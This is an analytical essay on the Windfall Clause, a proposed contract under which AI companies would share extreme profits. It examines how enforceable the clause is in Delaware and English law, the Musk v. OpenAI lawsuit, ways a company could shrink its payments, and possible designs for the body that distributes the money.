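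The main exception is the Revlon case of the 1980s. Revlon, a cosmetics company, was fighting off a hostile takeover and gave a friendlier bidder an option on valuable assets, plus a fee if the friendly deal fell through. The court blocked both, despite the bidder's contract rights. It seems to have seen the bidder as helping to shut out the rival rather than as an innocent outsider.

An independent distributor looks more like Kinder Morgan. But if the chief executive had picked its trustees and causes, a shareholder could argue that the distributor had taken part in the directors' misconduct. Kinder Morgan was also paying for what it got, and courts protect good-faith buyers more readily than people who receive gifts. O'Keefe and colleagues call an injunction "very unlikely", which seems right for an independent distributor but too confident for one the company controls.

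A shareholder who waited for the windfall before suing would probably be too late anyway. Delaware courts generally give shareholders three years from the alleged wrong to bring this kind of claim. In *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993), a shareholder sued in 1990 over an allegedly self-dealing contract, signed in 1986, that chartered seven ships for ten years. The shareholder argued that every payment was a fresh wrong, but the court held that any wrong happened when Seaboard took on the obligation and that the later payments were just debts.

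By that reasoning, shareholders would have three years after the company signed the Windfall Clause to sue. That deadline protected the Clause well when a windfall seemed forty years away, but a company that signs now could conceivably earn one before the deadline. Delaware courts can also pause the three-year period if directors hid what they were doing. If the company and the distributor later amended the contract, shareholders would probably get another three years to challenge the changes.

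O'Keefe and colleagues point out that directors might lawfully sign because a windfall was unlikely, but later be unable to pay lawfully because $268 billion was an unreasonable gift. They again answer that the expected cost at signing is what counts. If the law protects the decision to sign, it shouldn't require directors to break the contract later. This must be the better view, since the directors of an insurance company don't break their duties by paying claims after a hurricane.

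Still, this only means that directors may pay. If refusing would be cheaper, directors who look after their shareholders have a reason to refuse.

### What the distributor could win

If the company has already earned windfall profits, the distributor has a fairly simple claim for a debt. It needs to prove the company's profit and the size of the world economy, and the payment schedule then determines the amount owed.

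Breaches are harder to remedy when they happen before a payment is due. John Bridge argues in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that English courts would often award the distributor far too little. Bridge expected similar problems in other common law countries, but was a law student when writing the post and shelved the project in 2023. The most worrying case is one where a company close to a windfall breaches the contract by selling or licensing its technology to a buyer that hasn't signed. The distributor has then lost a chance of future payments rather than a sum already due.

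English courts compensate only for losses that both sides knew, when they signed, were a "not unlikely" result of a breach. They value a lost chance according to its odds, but award nothing if they consider it "remote speculation". In the earlier example of a company that would owe $268 billion a year from 2031, the promise is worth $92 billion at a 5% chance of success and $18 billion at 1%. A judge who thinks such profits are too far-fetched might award nothing, though the company's own files would probably contain the best evidence that they were plausible.

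The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, an order that the company do what it promised. English courts grant this only if damages are inadequate, and never for a promise given in exchange for nothing. They also won't make the company break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith. So if the company has already sold its technology to an innocent buyer, the distributor may be able to get only damages.

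Bridge suggests several fixes but doesn't think any of them is certain to work. The parties could appoint experts in advance to value a lost windfall, but the company would push for sceptics, and experts disagree so much that the award could vary widely. Alternatively, the contract could state that both sides accept that a windfall is more than remote speculation. Bridge thinks a court would probably strike this out as a penalty, because it could make the company pay billions for the loss of profits that might never have come.

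That statement would also be awkward for the directors, who can more easily justify signing if a windfall is unlikely. A 1% chance might suit everyone, since it is low enough to keep the promise's expected cost small but high enough for a court to see some value in the promise. The company's lawyers would have to word the statement very carefully.

The most promising fix is for the company to pay in shares. English courts treat some kinds of shares as irreplaceable, so they are more willing to order a company to hand them over. A special class of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere would fit that description well.

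Even a perfect remedy may not deter a company from refusing to pay, because if it loses, it mostly pays what it already owed. Suppose a fight over $268 billion would cost the company $2 billion in legal fees. Ignoring reputation, fighting would be worthwhile if the company had a better than 0.75% chance of winning. The company can also profit from delay. If it earns 10% a year on the money it withholds and the court awards the distributor 5% interest, it gains $13.4 billion for each year of delay. The contract could set a higher interest rate, as long as a court wouldn't consider it a penalty.

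Most large borrowers are similarly tempted not to repay but do so anyway, partly because they will need to borrow again. A company with trillions of dollars in profit may not need to. It would still care about its reputation to some extent, and Leike noted in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* that it would prefer a way out that doesn't damage its credibility too much. So a drawn-out lawsuit over what "profit" means seems more likely than an open refusal.

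### Who could sue, and who could settle

The distributor can sue because it is a party to the contract. If the distributor is short of money or too friendly with the company, someone else may need to sue instead.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could pressure a distributor that excused a signatory from paying. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who pointed out that attorneys general are usually the only people who can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, but have little incentive to do so. An elected attorney general might be especially reluctant to take on a big local employer over money that would mostly go abroad.

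Manne proposes that a charity's charter give an outside group, which he calls "contract plaintiffs", the right to monitor and sue the managers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest this as a way to keep the distributor honest. The Clause could also let the same group sue the signatory if the distributor failed to.

The intended beneficiaries would have a harder time enforcing the promise. American courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right. Someone who might one day receive a grant probably wouldn't qualify. If the money went to a trust for everyone alive, each person would have a stronger claim, but mainly against the trustees rather than the company.

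The company and the distributor could also renegotiate, which may be the biggest threat to full payment. If both sides think the distributor has an 80% chance of winning $268 billion, they might reasonably settle for about $214 billion, or $54 billion less than the company promised. A desperate distributor might take much less. In 1985, a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay its rival Pennzoil more than $10 billion. Texaco filed for bankruptcy, and Pennzoil eventually accepted $3 billion.

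To prevent a bad settlement, the contract could require an outside body to approve any change to its terms. Banning changes altogether would be unwise, because the parties are writing terms for an economy they can't foresee. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* offers legal tools for agreements about advanced AI that have to last through unforeseen changes.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the biggest attempt so far to hold an AI company to a public-benefit promise. Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI when it was a non-profit and sued in 2024 over its move towards profit. According to Finet, a legal writer, Musk claimed that his donation had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, had breached.

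The court denied Musk's early request for an injunction. OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that Musk had argued the company might never get proper approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both attorneys general later allowed a revised restructuring after OpenAI made concessions.

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject four claims before trial, including fraud. Two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, reached the jury. The trial lasted three weeks, but the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge upheld it. Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion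 OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

So the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise, or even whether it had made one that a court could enforce. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk gave his money without conditions. A Windfall Clause would make that argument much harder, because it would specify who owes what and when.

The time limit is a more useful warning, because the same kind of deadline that stops shareholders from attacking the Clause could also bar a claim by a distributor that is slow to sue. A missed payment is at least easier to date than a company's gradual drift from its mission. Delaware also lets the parties to a large written contract allow up to 20 years for bringing claims, and the Clause should probably specify the full 20 years.

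The case also suggests that rivals may bring such suits. Musk runs a competing AI company, and OpenAI argued that he had tried to poach its staff for a rival business. The jury never reached that defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Rivals have mixed motives, but they can afford three-week trials. Musk's claim also depended on his being a donor, whereas under the Clause the donor would be the company refusing to pay.

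If Musk had won his lawsuit against OpenAI, it and Microsoft could have been forced to give up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the judge was already holding a hearing on remedies when the verdict came in. It is mildly encouraging that the court treated a claim this large as fairly ordinary business.

A promise to "benefit humanity" is much harder to enforce than a debt. The Clause would replace that vague mission with a sum of money owed to an outsider. But in a report for the AI Now Institute on legal ways to enforce such missions, Lévesque finds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in structure but end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". If Lévesque is right, their boards would look hard for reasons not to pay.

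### A company more powerful than the courts

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would earn about $7 billion a day, so in two days it would make more than the US federal courts cost to run for a year.

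The company's data centres, bank accounts and staff would still be in places that governments control, so it would have trouble resisting if its home government wanted the contract enforced. The greater danger is that the government sides with the company or wants to keep the $268 billion at home. The US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, but that ban doesn't apply to Congress.

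It would help to choose a court in a country with stable institutions, and one whose rulings other countries enforce. The parties could also agree to arbitration, since more than 170 countries have signed a treaty to recognise foreign arbitration awards. The distributor could then pursue the company's assets abroad even if the company's home government was unhelpful.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees. The distributor may have very little money before the first big payment, so a promise to reimburse its fees after the case wouldn't be enough to get it through the case. It would be better to save part of the early payments, made at the 1% rate, as a legal fund. A signatory with Nvidia's profits last year would have paid $235 million, which is enough for a long lawsuit.

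Giving the distributor shares before the windfall arrives is probably the strongest safeguard. The company then couldn't escape the Clause merely by refusing to pay the distributor. It would have to take away the distributor's shares, or pay its other shareholders but not the distributor, and either would be easier to challenge in court. The shares would carry no votes, though, so the distributor couldn't make the company pay dividends.

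Finally, the signatory could promise the distributor access to any AI that would give the signatory an advantage in litigation. But the distributor would then depend on its opponent for its best legal help, and might have to go to court to get it. The distributor could use a competitor's AI instead, unless the signatory was far ahead of all its competitors, which is also when the signatory would probably owe the most.

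## How a company could reduce what it owes

A signatory could arrange its business to owe less without breaking the contract. In a 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues worried about contractual loopholes and "strategic accounting practices". In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed defences against three kinds of avoidance, but thought others probably remained. These defences work fairly well when a company only moves profit within its own group, but much less well when it actually earns less or when the profit goes to another company with the same shareholders.

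A company with profits of 1.5% of GWP, or $1.92 trillion at 2026 levels, would owe about $140 billion. The rate is 20% on profits above the windfall threshold and 1% on profits below it, so the company has a strong reason to reduce its reported profits by $640 billion, which would bring them down to the threshold, but very little reason to reduce them further.

### Moving profit within the group

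The simplest way to owe less is to book the profit in a company that hasn't signed the Clause. This fails if the signatory owns most of that company, because the Clause is based on consolidated profit. Spreading the profit over many subsidiaries fails for the same reason.

Parent and sister companies are harder to cover. If Google DeepMind signed and its parent Alphabet did not, Alphabet could book the profit from DeepMind's models in its search or cloud business. The company at the top of the group therefore has to sign. Its shareholders could later put a new holding company above it, so the contract should forbid that unless the new parent signs too.

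A signatory could reduce what it owes by giving up control of a joint venture. If it earns 1% of GWP itself and owns 51% of a venture that earns another 1%, its consolidated profit is 2% of GWP, and it owes $268 billion. If it cuts its stake to 49% and gives up control, it normally counts only 49% of the venture's profit and owes $137 billion. The signatory's own shareholders could buy the stake it sold. To prevent such reductions, the contract would have to cover ventures that the signatory influences as well as those it controls.

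### What tax havens can teach

Multinational companies already shift profits to tax havens to save tax. The best current estimate, from Gidron, Wier and Zucman's *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, is that they shifted $1,038 billion in 2023. That was about 7% of all corporate profit. It was also 34% of the profit companies booked outside their home countries, up from 4% in 1975.

The method assumes that if nobody shifted profit, foreign firms would earn as much profit per dollar of wages as local firms. Suppose foreign firms in a haven pay $10 billion in wages and report $60 billion in profit, while local firms earn 50 cents per dollar of wages. The method then counts $5 billion of the foreign firms' profit as genuine and $55 billion as shifted. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms reported profits of 667% of their wage bill in 2023. The figure for local firms was about 50% in 2015.

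Foreign firms might be more profitable anyway, which would make the estimate too high. But the earlier study that developed the method found that differences in capital, industry and research spending don't explain the gap. Its total for unusually large royalties, fees and interest payments to havens in 2015 was $649 billion, close to the $616 billion from the wage comparison.

Gidron and colleagues describe three ways to shift profit. Companies in the same group charge each other artificial prices, lend to each other at interest, or move patents and algorithms to an affiliate in a tax haven, which then collects royalties. None of these would reduce what a company owes under a Clause based on consolidated profit, because payments between members of a group cancel out in the group's accounts. The trillion-dollar figure is therefore a poor guide to how much profit would escape the Clause.

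All three methods could still work between companies with the same owners but separate accounts. Tax authorities counter artificial prices with the arm's-length principle, which requires affiliates to trade with each other as unrelated companies would. They struggle to enforce it even though they have the legal power to demand documents. A distributor would have only the audit rights in the contract, so it would probably do worse.

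### Paying shareholders first

Dividends don't reduce profit, so a company that paid out every dollar would still owe the full amount but have nothing left to pay it with. Delaware generally lets a company pay dividends only out of surplus, which is its assets minus its debts and a sum set aside as capital. A binding Clause payment is a debt, so it reduces the surplus. However, a company without a surplus can still pay "nimble dividends" out of its net profit for the current or previous year. O'Keefe and colleagues would close this gap by making the company pay the distributor first.

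Interest is a bigger problem because the Clause counts profit after interest. Shareholders could lend the company $8 trillion at 8%, and the company could use the money to buy back their shares. They would then receive $640 billion a year as interest instead of profit, and the company's profit would fall from 1.5% of GWP to 1%. The contract could prevent this by measuring profit before interest, or by limiting how much interest a company can deduct, as US tax law does.

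A company with few owners could also overpay them for assets. If it bought a patent worth $10 billion from its founder for $110 billion and later wrote off the excess, its profit would fall by $100 billion and its payment under the clause by up to $20 billion. Other shareholders would object unless they got a similar deal.

### Selling the AI, or splitting the company

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a signatory, XYZ Corp., that might sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed. The AI's future profits are worth X trillion dollars today, but two-thirds will go to the distributor, leaving a third for the shareholders. If XYZ sells the AI, the price counts as profit, so two-thirds of that goes to the distributor too. The shareholders are worse off selling unless the buyer pays at least X trillion dollars, and at that price the distributor gets at least as much as it would have without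 the sale.

Two-thirds is more than the schedule's top rate of 50%, but the argument works at any constant rate, and the schedule's rising rates make a late sale even less attractive. AI that earned 2% of GWP every year would be worth about 20% of GWP at a discount rate of 10%. If XYZ sold it for that much and the whole price counted as profit in one year, XYZ would owe 6.8% of GWP. If XYZ kept the AI, its future payments under the clause would be worth only 2.1% of GWP today. The buyer would have to pay about 29% of GWP to leave XYZ's shareholders as well off as if XYZ had kept the AI.

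Selling the AI early reverses the result. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of earning 2% of GWP a year from 2031. Ignoring corporate tax, that chance is worth about $870 billion, and a buyer that hasn't signed the clause could afford to pay nearly that much. If XYZ had no other profit that year, it would owe about $7 billion on the sale, whereas keeping the AI would cost its shareholders $92 billion in expected payments. Corporate tax on the sale could cancel the saving, but companies can often avoid that tax by arranging a merger or spin-off.

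The example also assumes that a buyer pays XYZ a fair price. XYZ could instead put the AI into a new company and give that company's shares to its own shareholders. The shareholders would still own the AI, and XYZ would have no sale price to count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on directors' duty to shareholders to prevent a bad sale, but the shareholders would gain from this transfer.

Splitting the whole company works in much the same way. If the company with profits of 1.5% of gross world product (GWP) became two equal companies, together they would owe about $17 billion instead of $140 billion. The split would save money unless it cost more than about $123 billion a year, or 6% of profit.

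The contract could require any company that receives the AI to sign it too, and could combine the separated companies' profits for, say, 20 years. But after a few years, the companies might have different owners and compete with each other. Treating them as one company would then be odd, especially if a competition authority had ordered the split.

### Spending the profit

Courts have stopped companies from twisting the definition of profit or revenue in a contract. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, describes a dispute over an agreement to share returns above $25 million. FX Group, which owed the money, wanted to subtract about $210 million of loan repayments first, but the court rejected this as commercially nonsensical. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Drafting overage clauses* describes a case in which a property developer owed a further sum that depended on its sales revenue. The developer tried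 to exclude what it had earned by selling the right to collect ground rents, but it lost before an independent expert and then in the courts, including the Court of Appeal.

These cases help less if the company really spends the money. The company at 1.5% of GWP could put a third of its profit, $640 billion, into extra research. US accounting rules generally deduct research costs in the year the company incurs them, so its profit would fall to 1% of GWP. Its payment would drop 92%, from $140 billion to $12 billion. Renting computing capacity would have the same effect. Buying chips would save less at first, because a company deducts their cost gradually over their useful life.

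| Use of the $640 billion | Profit that year (% of GWP) | Owed that year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as profit | 1.5 | $140 billion |
| Spend it on research or rented computing | 1.0 | $12 billion |
| Buy chips that last five years | 1.4 | $114 billion |

If the company bought that many chips every year, its deductions would also reach $640 billion a year by the fifth year.

Reinvestment may only delay the payment. If the research brought in $704 billion the following year, a return of 10%, and the company was still in the 20% bracket, it would owe an extra $141 billion, which is the $128 billion it saved plus 10%. The distributor loses if the research fails, or if the company reports the eventual profit in a lower bracket. A company could also keep reinvesting for decades, which would not help someone who lost a job this year.

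Shareholders wouldn't want a company to waste a dollar to reduce its windfall payment by 20 cents, but managers might be less careful. O'Keefe and colleagues list unnecessary capital spending as a way to keep profits artificially low. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks notes that chief executives have more freedom over capital spending than over dividends, although the board still has a say in the total. A minimum payment based on revenue would limit the delay in payments, but it would also charge companies whose costs really are high.

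Stricter accounting terms could push companies further towards real spending. In *Incentives and Corporate Decisions*, Biddle describes how managers kept managing their results, but by different means, after firms adopted rules for taking back executives' pay over misstated earnings.

Paying staff in shares also lowers reported profit, because accounting rules treat the shares as a cost even though no cash leaves the company. Cash salaries lower profit too, so replacing $100 billion of them with shares of equal value wouldn't change what the company owes. It would owe less only if total pay rose. Raising pay makes most sense when the staff own much of the company, since paying them $100 billion as wages instead of dividends would reduce what the company owes by up to $20 billion.

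### Cutting prices and helping friends

A signatory could give the $640 billion to its customers as lower prices. Its shareholders would lose $512 billion and the distributor $128 billion, so the distributor would in effect pay a fifth of the cost of a price war. If the signatory drove out its rivals, it could later raise prices, earn more and owe more, but it would also be more dominant. US antitrust law might not prevent this because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, it doesn't forbid a monopoly gained without anticompetitive conduct. Customers would also be getting cheaper AI, which makes it hard to call the price cuts avoidance.

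Selling AI at a discount looks much more like avoidance if only companies connected to the signatory get the discount. The signatory could sell AI cheaply to a drug company that its main shareholders own, or overpay a chip supplier in which they have a large stake. The profit would then appear in the accounts of a company that owes nothing under the clause. The contract could require market prices for such deals, but a new AI system may not have a market price. It is also difficult to decide which companies count as connected, because index funds own shares in nearly every large listed company.

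### Would market value or shares be harder to manipulate?

Basing payments on a company's market value would defeat some of these tactics. Research that investors expect to be profitable doesn't lower the share price, and a price war that the company seems likely to win may raise it. But dividends would reduce the bill, because a company worth $20 trillion that pays out $1 trillion is worth about $19 trillion afterwards. Replacing shares with debt or splitting the company would also reduce the bill. An unlisted company has no daily share price, only valuations that it negotiates with investors from time to time.

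A fixed threshold would also tempt executives to time changes in the share price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Do CEO Mega Grants Pay Out for Companies and Shareholders?* (2026) examines very large share awards, 63% of which had performance triggers. Airbnb's 2020 award to its chief executive, for example, had ten share-price targets between $125 and $485. The incentive to raise the price increases sharply near each target, so executives may change their behaviour to reach it. Under a Clause based on market value, they might instead want to keep the company's value just below a threshold, perhaps by delaying good news until after the measurement date. Using the average price over a year would make this harder. Executives with awards like Airbnb's would also lose money by holding the price down.

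A promise based on shares the distributor already owns would be harder to get around than one based on profit or market value. If the distributor owned a fifth of the company, it would own a fifth of whatever the company's research produced, and if the company spun off its AI, the distributor would normally get a fifth of the new company too. Directors would also owe it duties as a shareholder. They could still issue new shares too cheaply, overpay executives or do favours for a controlling shareholder, but these would hurt the other shareholders too, who would then also have reason to sue. Much of this protection disappears if the company issues the distributor's shares only after its profit crosses a threshold, because the company could then use the same tactics to keep its profit below that threshold.

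## Who would receive the money

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe the distributor $268 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues set four tests for a distributor and sketch three possible designs, but they don't settle who should spend the money.

### Four tests

The first test is effectiveness, which means the distributor should do as much good as possible with each dollar. That could include good of any kind, or only repairing the harm AI does. A German translator who loses a job to AI has a strong claim if the aim is to repair harm, but a weak one if any good counts, because the same money would do far more for someone in extreme poverty.

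A distributor also has to be accountable, so that the people in charge can't spend the money on their friends or favour their own country. It could publish written reasons for its decisions, require two people to approve each payment, reward whistleblowers and submit to outside review. It needs legitimacy as well, because even an honest and competent body may have no right to decide for everyone else. People could elect some of the decision-makers, international organisations could have a say, or individuals could have the right to sue. Finally, companies have to find the arrangement acceptable or they won't sign. They may want public credit or some influence over the spending.

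These aims conflict. Letting a company influence how the money is spent makes signing more attractive, but Larks warned that it could make the AI race worse. Voters may prefer projects near home to ones that do more good elsewhere. A rule that sounds fair can also give absurd results. If every country got an equal share of $268 billion, Tuvalu would receive more than $100,000 per person and India less than $1.

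### A fund run by experts

Experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology would manage the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund. They would give grants to the projects that improved people's lives most per dollar.

Most of the fund's safeguards are meant to keep governments from capturing it. The managers would come from different countries and live in different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their home or host country. Each grant would need several approvals. Votes could be secret, so that someone who bribed a manager couldn't check how that manager had voted. The fund could also cap how much any one country received, though a supermajority of managers could lift the cap in an emergency.

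Some of these rules would make the fund less effective. Many of the world's poorest people live in a few large countries, such as Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a tight cap would keep money from them. A Nigerian economist who knew which projects worked in Nigeria couldn't approve them.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest paying managers bonuses based on how many years of healthy life their grants buy per dollar, as estimated by an independent auditor. A manager could game a simple average by funding one very effective project and holding back the rest of the money. To prevent this, the auditor could compare the managers' best-spent million dollars, then their second-best million, and so on. The bonuses would still favour vaccines over medical research, because they would be based on the previous two years' results.

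The fund's charter would let "contract plaintiffs", the outside groups that Manne proposed, monitor the managers and sue them. This would work only if the managers neither chose nor paid these groups. Setting aside 0.1% of each payment would give the groups $268 million a year in this example, enough to pay for a lot of monitoring. But courts are much better at detecting theft than at judging which spending does more good, such as mosquito nets or schools.

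The company would have no seat on the fund, but it would get publicity. The fund could require grant recipients to advertise the company's role, which would give thousands of charities a reason not to criticise the company.

### A trust for everyone alive

Under the Windfall Trust sketch, every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of a single trust. The trustees would decide how much to pay out and how much to invest for later. Beneficiaries could sue trustees who violated their duties.

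Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* uses two existing schemes to illustrate why a legal right to the money matters. Alaska typically pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from its oil revenues, but the state can cut the payments when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenues. Tribal law protects those payments, and the tribe holds children's shares in trust until they grow up.

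A worldwide trust would be much harder to run because hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity and more than a billion adults have no bank account. Equal shares of $268 billion would come to about $33 each. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, so the trust would probably need contract plaintiffs too.

The trust would be based in a country unlikely to nationalise it. The Clause could also create several trusts in different countries and stop payments to any that a government took over.

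Unusually, the trust could also offer to buy the company or its assets, perhaps with the consent of most beneficiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues say this would appeal to shareholders, who would get some of their money back. It would also make the trust easy to abuse, since trustees friendly to the company could overpay. Buying the company at a fair price would be slow. At a 10% discount rate, a company that earned 2% of GWP every year might be worth about $18 trillion after tax and Clause payments, so the trust's entire income would buy about 1.5% of it a year.

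### Teams that use AI for development

The AI for Good Fund would pay for work that uses AI to advance the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty and hunger. An oversight body would create specialised teams, or "pods", for areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. It would monitor the pods and could merge or close them. Each pod would choose its own projects and could hire researchers, collect training data or pay for computing power. A pod for unemployment caused by AI wouldn't have to use AI, and could pay people to study or help in their communities.

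The oversight body's board could include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives, so that no one group controlled it. The body could release money only to the pods, and contract plaintiffs could sue if it interfered with the pods' work.

The UN goals give the fund some legitimacy because governments have already agreed on them. The goals run only until 2030, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest then adopting other shared aims, such as those in human rights and environmental treaties. *AI wealth should contribute to environmental and development goals, argues ECI researcher*, from the Environmental Change Institute, describes an Oxford researcher's case for using AI wealth for similar ends.

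This design gives AI companies the most influence, because they could sit on the board and also supply what the pods need. A signatory could deduct donated AI services from its bill if a pod had asked for them. If those services had a list price of $10 billion but cost $3 billion to provide, deducting the list price would save the company $7 billion. The contract should therefore value such donations at cost.

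### Worldwide or national?

O'Keefe and colleagues assume the money should be shared worldwide, mainly because AI's problems are global and money does more good in poor countries. Countries without AI companies will also struggle to tax the profits. Yelizarova cites a PwC forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion going to the Global South outside China. She adds that people everywhere have a claim on the gains because AI companies built their systems on public data and humanity's accumulated knowledge.

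The case for national sharing is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a government that spends the money badly, but not the managers of a private fund. If the distributor gave $268 billion to the world's 800 million poorest people, they would get about $335 each. A foreign body would then probably have more money to spend in the Democratic Republic of the Congo than the elected government has in its entire budget.

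The other argument for national sharing is political, because the Clause needs the support of the company's home government. If $268 billion were shared only among Americans, each would get about $780, compared with $33 if it were shared worldwide. An American politician could easily campaign on that difference.

Recent political support has mostly gone to national schemes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the big American AI companies, which *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) describes as a $7 trillion portfolio. Most Americans backed making AI firms hand over half their stock, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

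National ownership creates a conflict of interest, because a government with a large stake in AI companies profits when they do. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may see a sovereign wealth fund partly as insurance against regulation.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a compromise in which every country gets some money, possibly in proportion to its population. If a tenth of the $268 billion were distributed this way, the United States would get about $1.1 billion, which few Americans would notice. Poor countries might gain from giving the company's home country a larger share, if that made the scheme more likely to survive politics there. As an invented example, suppose a purely worldwide scheme had a 50% chance of surviving, and giving the home country a fifth of the money raised the chance to 70%. The rest of the world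 would then get 56% of the money on average, instead of about 50%.

### Cash or public goods?

The best argument for cash is that people usually know what they need. Cash also gives officials fewer opportunities for corruption. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that cash is very good at reducing poverty, but they don't want the distributor to rely on it alone. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that preventing malaria and treating intestinal worms did more good per dollar than giving cash. Universal payments also don't target the people AI harms, and someone who receives $33 is unlikely to spend it on vaccine research that would benefit everyone.

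The distributor could fund the best health programmes in full and still have most of its money left. Global spending on malaria, for example, falls roughly $5 billion a year short of the World Health Organization's target, and closing that gap would use only about 2% of $268 billion. Research and infrastructure could absorb some of the rest, but giving people cash is probably the easiest way to spend such large sums without waste.

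The distributor could also let the public choose which public goods to fund. O'Keefe and colleagues favor a method that Vitalik Buterin and colleagues proposed in 2018, which rewards projects for having many supporters. For each project, it adds up the square roots of people's contributions and squares the total. If 100 people give a project $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which the distributor pays $9,900. If one person gives the whole $100, the distributor adds nothing. The method depends on reliable identity checks, because a rich donor who could pose as 100 people would secure the larger sum for the project.

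### Sharing profits but not control

A common objection to the Clause is that it shares the profits from AI but leaves the technology under private control. O'Keefe and colleagues sympathise, but they think who should control AI is a harder question than who should benefit from it, and they defend only the modest claim that the gains should be shared widely. They do insist that private companies shouldn't decide who benefits.

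These two problems are hard to separate, though it is reasonable for a proposal to solve only one. A company that paid $268 billion would keep about $2.3 trillion before tax, more than eight times what the distributor received, and could spend some of it fighting the Clause.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing AI's gains by how much control they give people over the capital that produces them. Philanthropy comes last because it gives them none. Basic income is a little better, since people can still vote for the government that pays it. A public wealth fund gives them more control because it can also vote as a shareholder, and people who own shares themselves can vote directly. People would have the most control if they owned machines that they could physically switch off.

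This ranking reflects a worry that workers won political power partly because they could strike, and would lose that leverage if machines did all the work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. The Clause is more secure than ordinary philanthropy because it is a contract, but it gives recipients no more control over the company.

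Anthony Aguirre's proposed Sovereign Automation Fund would go further by having a public body buy shares in AI companies and give people, perhaps everyone in the world, dividends and voting rights that they couldn't sell. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this would be extremely expensive and that boards would resist. A board can use a "poison pill", which typically lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a buyer's stake passes a limit, sometimes as low as 10%. At Alphabet, the founders' special shares would prevent the fund from gaining control anyway. A Clause that paid in shares would avoid the cost of buying them, but under the 2020 proposal those shares would carry no votes.

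The ban on selling matters too. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse, many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova argues that this helped create the oligarchs.

### The organisation called the Windfall Trust

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, tried to set up a trust fund that would belong to all of humanity. In *The Windfall Trust*, the institute describes its plans for the fund and says that by late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate non-profit.

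The early plan was for the Windfall Trust to receive the money under a Windfall Clause. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, which summarises a talk by Yelizarova, the legal forms considered included a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf (a perpetual endowment under Islamic law). The trust would have paid the poorest people first and raised the income floor as more money came in. Paying the poorest first would do more good than the equal shares in the 2020 sketch, but most people would wait a long time for a payment.

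The organisation now does quite different work, and IACC's *Adrian Brown* page describes it as a non-profit "policy accelerator" that helps governments and others prepare for AI's economic effects. Brown, its chief executive, previously co-founded the Centre for Public Impact. *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a catalogue of policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI, and says IACC wants to help develop preparedness plans for individual countries. The organisation also publishes essays and a fortnightly newsletter, which began with *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1*.

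No AI company is known to have promised the Windfall Trust a share of its profits, and the organisation doesn't appear to have a fund to distribute. Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, still wants a global dividend but thinks the original Clause probably isn't enough, because companies can shift or reinvest their profits. She also suggests looking at equity stakes, taxes, and charges on companies that replace many of their workers with AI. An AI company that wanted to sign the Clause today would probably first have to help create an organisation to distribute the money.

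## What AI companies have promised so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have each put a large block of their own shares into an organisation meant to use them for the public. OpenAI's foundation owned 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, and Anthropic's fund started with 5% of Anthropic a year later. Both companies set these shares aside before earning any windfall, whereas a signatory to the Windfall Clause would owe part of its profit afterwards. OpenAI once limited what its investors could earn, which was much closer to the Clause, but it dropped the limit in 2025.

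### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the non-profit.

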